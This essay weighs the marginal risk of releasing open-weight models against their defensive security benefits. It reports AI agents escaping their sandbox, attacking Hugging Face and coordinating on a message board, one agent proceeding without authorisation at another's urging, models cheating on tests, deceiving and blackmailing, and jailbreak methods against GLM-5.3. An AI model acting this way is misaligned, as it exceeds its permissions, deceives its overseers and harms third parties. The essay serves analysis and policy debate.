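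*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examines behaviour that no user requested. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on synthetic records of multi-step tool use that imitated the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. It then tested whether the model would leak information or blackmail someone to pursue a goal in simulated situations. After training on harmless records, the model's rate of such behaviour rose to 15.5 percent. After training on ToolACE, an existing dataset for teaching tool use, the rate was 7.3 percent, a small but detectable increase over the original model. When the training data came from a model prompted to misbehave, filtering out the harmful actions did not meaningfully reduce the behaviour. The effect appeared only in particular settings.

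Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence, though from a closed model. It followed a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on the tests for programming tasks. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a baseline model became less so. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the danger comes from rewarding bad shortcuts rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

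*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning can cause wider misbehaviour, but that the result depends heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misbehaving model almost at once, but much of that effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. With length controlled, the models could misbehave, recover and misbehave again. An agent trained by an outsider will not necessarily misbehave, but a trainer who sees good behaviour after a quick correction should not rely on it lasting.

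Users can learn little about these harms from the original developer's safety tests. Even OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did not cover problems that a legitimate company might create by mistake.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented loss of control so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. In May and June, the company was using reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. It had blocked many of the agents from using the internet or contacting each other, but they did both through an internal service for installing software. During one training run, attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code became more frequent. Training then reinforced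 this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the July incident.

In July, OpenAI tested the agents on ExploitGym, where each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some were impossible. Agents working on them looked for ways to cheat and set up an improvised message board to share what they found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI to read most of the records, so their counts are approximate.

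The two reports differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary motive. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

Several agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One paused because it lacked authorisation, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. This is a small example of the interaction that Williams and colleagues fear, although most of these agents were copies of one model.

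The number of agents that joined also illustrates a shared cause. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 10 percent chance of joining, about 120 would have joined, and the chance of 700 joining would have been almost zero. In fact they had similar training, a common message board and the same mistaken belief about the scorer. They also divided up the work, so each additional agent could make the attack more effective.

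OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. An internal team saw signs of the problem in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach, but the company was not running it on these tests.

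Because the model was closed, OpenAI had the only copy when it stopped the tests, quarantined the weights and delayed other training. If an agent built from open weights behaved this way, its operator could shut it down, but nobody could withdraw the other copies of the weights, and the original developer might never hear about it.

The software around the model also mattered. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026) takes this as support for the view that safety depends mostly on the system around a model, including its permissions and monitoring. People who build agents from open weights can add such protections, such as the agent framework described in *Let It Flow* (2025), which can intercept destructive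 commands before they run. However, a downloaded model does not come with these protections, and the careless users most likely to have accidents are the least likely to set them up.

### The case that closed models matter more

Other closed agents have misbehaved besides those in the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some escaped their restricted environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. The report covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It shows that keeping weights private does not prevent such behaviour, but METR did not study agents built from open weights, so the report cannot show whether they misbehave less often.

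*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger is that AI systems will improve themselves until nobody can contain them. According to the post, whose author works for a company that serves open-weight models, current open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work long enough to start this process. Smaller developers also lack the computing power for the research and training involved, and the leading companies' internal models are far ahead, with a lead that is probably growing. On this view, governments should stop the most advanced development, which does not require banning open weights.

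Someone who downloads a model doesn't acquire the data centres needed to build its successor, which is a strong argument against expecting open weights to lead to runaway self-improvement. But a serious loss of control doesn't require self-improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hacking skill, persistence and a route to the internet. Reinforcement fine-tuning can increase a model's hacking skill and persistence for a small fraction of what a leading company spends.

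The limits on ability may not last long either. In its account of the incident, OpenAI expects open-source models to "soon reach comparable capabilities". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed models' lead at about six months and argues that this limits the threat of a takeover. If the closed models were safe, they could warn people and help them prepare during that time, and would still give defenders an advantage afterwards. The essay acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make such models safe, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that they will be safe in time.

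An Astral Codex Ten essay treats misuse as the greater concern and predicts that governments will act once a first serious incident has frightened the public. Acting then may work for harms that start small and are easy to see. The essay makes an exception for a superintelligent AI, which would try to stay hidden until ready to strike. Even after smaller losses of control, a government could block new releases but could not recover weights already in circulation.

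The marginal risk of an open release can be significant even if closed models are the bigger problem. Suppose closed models carry a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and agents built from a new open release would carry an independent 1 percent chance. Publishing the weights would raise the total from 10 to 10.9 percent. A government that could deal with only one of these risks should start with the closed models, as danielms recommends. The developer of the open model has no control over the risk from closed models, but it decides whether to add the other 0.9 percentage points.

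## Defensive benefits and what they require

An agent that could help an attacker break into a computer system could also help the system's owner find the weakness first. The fifth premise of the marginal-risk argument is that benefits like this exceed the harm a release adds. Supporters of a release who leave out harm that existing models already make possible must also leave out benefits that those models already provide. The marginal benefit is therefore

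B = E[V | release] − E[V | comparison case],

where V is the value of the harm that people prevent with AI and of their other gains from it, such as research.

In the earlier invented example, attackers could already cause 22 units of harm a year by fine-tuning the best open model. A monitored service would raise this to 24, and publishing the weights would raise it to 27. Suppose defenders prevent 30 units a year with existing tools, and would prevent 34 with the service or 36 with the weights. Compared with keeping the model private, publishing adds 6 units of benefit and 5 of harm, for a net gain of 1. The service adds 4 units of benefit and 2 of harm, for a net gain of 2, so it is better than publishing, even though publishing is better than keeping the model private.

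### Which benefits need the weights

Defenders can find and repair many software flaws without published weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Closed models are still better at turning flaws into working attacks, which defenders do to show that a flaw is serious. Baptista and Chen report that in a six-hour test run by Z.ai, Claude Mythos 5 completed 247 such tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. A defender who can already use Mythos 5 would gain little from GLM-5.3's weights for this purpose.

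Defenders without that access gain more from open weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, US closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. The DeepLearning.AI letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar but smaller problem, in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan the program OpenWorker for security problems.

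Open weights solved a problem for Hugging Face that arose because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Providers could fix this by verifying security teams in advance, though that would not help a company that first applies during a break-in. The case also provides little evidence about the benefit of publishing GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face already had GLM-5.2, and the newer model's marginal benefit includes only what it would have done better.

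Added agency should increase this benefit because repairing a flaw is a long task. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. A company could also fine-tune an agent on its own unusual software.

Using a model privately depends more directly on having its weights. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites logs and vulnerability reports that cannot easily leave an organisation's internal systems. A closed provider could install its model on a customer's premises, but the customer would have to trust the provider, and the provider would have to trust the customer not to copy the weights. Privacy matters more with agents, because an agent investigating a network needs to see far more of it than a chatbot answering questions about it. An organisation that runs its own agent must also control and monitor it, which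 a small hospital or water company may do badly.

Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. An existing open model is often enough, and a new release helps most when researchers want to study abilities that older models lack, such as sustaining a plan for hours. The ability to add agency matters here too, because researchers have to carry out reinforcement fine-tuning to learn how it changes a model's behaviour. A company could let selected researchers work with private weights on its premises, but it would then choose who studies its model.

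The broadest claimed benefit is that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Monitored access can't provide this benefit, because the provider can change the model, raise the price or close the account. As agents take over more work, depending on one supplier becomes riskier, and the ability to train one's own agent becomes more valuable. But a third company's strong open model probably reduces this dependence less than the first company's did. Large-scale fine-tuning is also expensive, so some of the power would pass to whoever owns the most chips.

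### The dispute over attack and defence

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to tools than attackers. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026) describes a situation in which attackers have the better access.

Saxe writes that attackers who used closed models had to keep replacing fake accounts and trick the model into helping. Even if they succeeded, the provider could later find their methods and targets in its logs. GLM-5.2 removed these obstacles. Saxe calls it the first open-weight model widely accepted as a capable long-horizon agent, and it can run privately on eight H200 chips. Saxe expects that fine-tuning it to accept any request would be trivial, and that criminals will soon sell access to such models as they already sell malware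 and stolen passwords.

The argument depends on agency more than on any single skill. Saxe writes that most criminal hacking isn't held up by one difficult step, so an agent that helps with many steps could change it greatly. One person could supervise several agents while they break into a network, hide there and spread. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept Mythos from most defenders, even though staff watched for misuse on the servers where the model ran.

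Anthropic's own records suggest that monitoring deterred fewer attackers than Saxe implies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group linked to Russian espionage used Claude to target more than 20 organisations. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, its agents rebuilt the malware until the product missed it. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. These attackers all used Claude models that Anthropic could monitor.

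But monitoring also allowed Anthropic to find these operations, shut them down and warn other companies. Nobody could have done that through the model if the attackers had run GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports Lambert's observation that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. That may partly be because closed providers keep records of what their users do, which makes attacks with their models much easier to document.

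Saxe may also have exaggerated what GLM-5.2 could do alone. Lawfare was more cautious in June 2026, writing that open-weight models were speeding up expert attackers' work but could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request. GLM-5.3 has since come closer to doing so.

Saxe concludes that defenders should get much wider access to the best models, even if attackers sometimes reach them too. Security teams would use the models directly, and security vendors would build products on them. This argument supports wider supervised access to closed models. It gives little support to publishing another set of weights, since Saxe thinks private access is what attackers had lacked.

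### What decides the balance

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Open-source developers often publish the repaired code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. Security engineers call this delay the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of it in Firefox.

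The model received the details of a Firefox version and the public code changes made since. It had to pick out the security fixes, work out the flaws behind them and combine those flaws into an attack. It succeeded against all six releases that Ament and colleagues tried, using about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. The Russian news site Linux.org.ru reports that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop, and that a similar attempt against Chrome failed after costing about $100,000.

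If X is the number of days from publication of a fix until an attacker has a working exploit, and R is the number of days until the fix reaches users, then users are exposed for

max(0, R − X) days.

Suppose a fix takes 14 days to reach users. If building the exploit takes 20 days, users are safe. If an agent can build it in 2 days, they are exposed for 12. A better agent that needs only 1 day adds one day of exposure, whereas delivering the fix a week sooner removes seven. Once exploits take a day or two to build, defenders can gain far more from faster delivery than attackers can from a slightly faster model. A better model may still do great harm by breaking software that earlier models could not, possibly including Chrome.

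An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert points out that someone using the Firefox flaw would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. Agents could help with that too.

Old equipment fares worst under the formula. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan mentions systems whose makers no longer support them and organisations that install updates inconsistently. A machine that never gets a fix stays exposed indefinitely, and finding more flaws in it helps only if the owner replaces or isolates it.

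Speed depends partly on who adopts agents first. An attacker can try a new model on the day it appears and ignore most of its failures, while a hospital must make sure an automated repair won't stop its records system. But defenders can move quickly when they have to. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how people using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Amazon saw attackers exploiting a flaw by 17 October, four days before the planned announcement. At the Internet Archive, which runs old versions of PHP, staff wrote fixes with Claude and simulated attacks with models running on their own machines, and the site was soon back online.

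The Archive needed a closed model for the repair and an open one to run simulated attacks locally without a provider's permission. Existing open models were evidently good enough for the simulated attacks, so the case supports having open models available but doesn't establish how much another release would add.

Defenders also need money, though less to run a model than to train one. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Small defenders and small criminals can both afford that. A state, a ransomware group or a security company might pay for large-scale reinforcement fine-tuning, but the volunteers who maintain widely used software generally can't. They would depend on someone else to train a repair agent and share it.

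Training may also favour attack, because a working exploit is easier to score automatically than a good repair. A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything that customers rely on, and existing tests may not catch everything it breaks. Even after an agent writes a good repair, people have to review and install it. Fine-tuning can therefore speed up most of an attacker's work while leaving some of the slowest parts of defence unchanged.

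### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model and the company strengthened its safeguards. Axios reports that the company had trained the model to find flaws.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield". It reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and others in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

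These are real benefits if the flaws are as serious as Z.ai says, but Z.ai found the flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and it could run the scans on its own servers. The benefits therefore appear in both terms of the formula for marginal benefit and cancel out. The marginal benefit of publishing the weights comes from what other people found or repaired with GLM-5.3 that they could not have with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's scans or a supervised closed model.

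According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Z.ai offers a cheaper alternative. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before.

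Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick. A month later, Anthropic released its own tests, in which Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and that the same attacks did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

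According to Donweb's summary of the Anthropic report, pretending to be a security tester got the model to cooperate 64 percent of the time, and writing the beginning of its private reasoning for it worked 92 percent of the time. Editing the weights to remove refusals worked every time. Anthropic's team did this on its first attempt for about $4,400 of computing, and other developers published edited versions within days of the release. The test didn't run the resulting code, so it measured only whether the model would cooperate.

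Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a comparison that favors Claude is useful advertising. But outside evidence supports its main finding about capability. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment later showed a practical attack. Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less informative about the decision to publish the weights, because anyone with the weights of a Claude model could presumably try to remove its refusals too.

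On the other side of the wider argument, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the US to develop more open models. Nvidia makes chips for training and running them. More open models mean more organisations buying or renting chips, whereas a market with a few closed providers leaves Nvidia dependent on a few large customers. Z.ai also has an interest in openness, because free weights attract users to its paid service and a list of 2,400 flaws is good publicity.

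### What two weeks could achieve

The two-week delay gave the few partners with early access a chance to find flaws in their own software before the public could download the model. That might have been enough time to repair an important product. The delay also gave everyone else notice that a stronger open model was coming.

Z.ai's 14-day delay was too short for most repairs to reach users. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which had hacking abilities comparable to those of Z.ai's model. The delay therefore extended the time defenders had to prepare by about 11 percent, from 129 days to 143. Most of that time had passed before the delay began, and only defenders with access to a strong closed model could have made full use of it.

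A delay also works better against old flaws than new ones. The PHP flaw had existed for 14 years, so someone with early access could have found and repaired it. Ament and colleagues attacked Firefox versions that Mozilla released in September and October, weeks after the weights became public. Many of the flaws behind such attacks are exposed only when developers publish fixes, so longer access in August would not have closed a patch gap that opened in October. Software makers have to deliver updates faster every time to deal with those flaws.

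Strengthening the safeguards achieved the least. Stronger safeguards may have stopped some people who would only have typed a harmful request, but anyone willing to spend $4,400 or download an edited copy of the model could get around them.

### Alternatives to publishing at once

The alternatives preserve different benefits:

| Policy | Finding and repairing flaws | Private use | Research on the weights | Less concentrated control |
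|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Partners first, then everyone | After the delay | After the delay | After the delay |
| Vetted access | Approved defenders only | Only if the provider installs the model on site | Only by special arrangement | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning with checks | Customers with permitted tasks | No | Limited to what the provider allows | Slight |
| Publication with limits on compute providers | Everyone | Yes, on private hardware | Yes | Mostly |

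A staged release delays the benefits of open weights without giving any up, and it lets the developer cancel publication if partners discover something alarming. But it gives the selected partners an advantage over their competitors, and they may leak information or the model itself. A fixed publication date helps everyone plan, including attackers, and creates pressure to publish even if repairs are late. A developer could instead tie publication to results, such as the share of users who have received the most important fixes. That would make the delay more useful, but one slow software company could then hold up the release indefinitely.

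Vetted access lets defenders use strong models while the provider keeps logs and can close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the versions of their models that are best at hacking. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing are good evidence that vetted access can work on a large scale. But some defenders are left without access. A small security company may lack the reputation to pass the checks, and a foreign hospital may not want to depend on a US firm's approval. Providers could approve more defenders in advance, in line with Saxe's argument, but every extra account is another that criminals might steal.

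Hosted fine-tuning would let customers add agency to a model without receiving its weights. A customer would supply tasks and a way to score them, and the provider would train the model and run it on its own servers. A software company could get an agent trained to repair its own product, and the provider could refuse to train one to attack other people's. It would be hard to allow one and prevent the other, because an agent that repairs flaws must first find them. The provider would also have to test each finished model as well as check the training data, because Hahm and colleagues found that harmless agent data made small models complete more harmful tasks. The customer would have to reveal its code and tasks to the provider, and could use only the training methods on offer.

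Limits on compute providers could still apply after a model's weights are published. Companies that rent out chips could check the identity of anyone starting a large training run and ask its purpose. A project like INTELLECT-3, which used 512 chips for two months, would be hard to miss. Legitimate companies could continue training after a check, and people would keep most of the benefits of open weights.

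Small jobs would be much harder to catch. Donweb reports that Anthropic's team needed about 2,200 chip-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which eight chips could supply in under twelve days. Saxe's private agent also runs on eight chips, and from outside it might look like any other business software. A compute provider would have to inspect what its customers run to tell these uses apart, and that would remove the privacy many customers want from open weights. Attackers could also buy their own chips or rent them in a country without such rules. These limits might therefore slow people who train powerful new agents, but they would do little about anyone who downloads one that is already trained.
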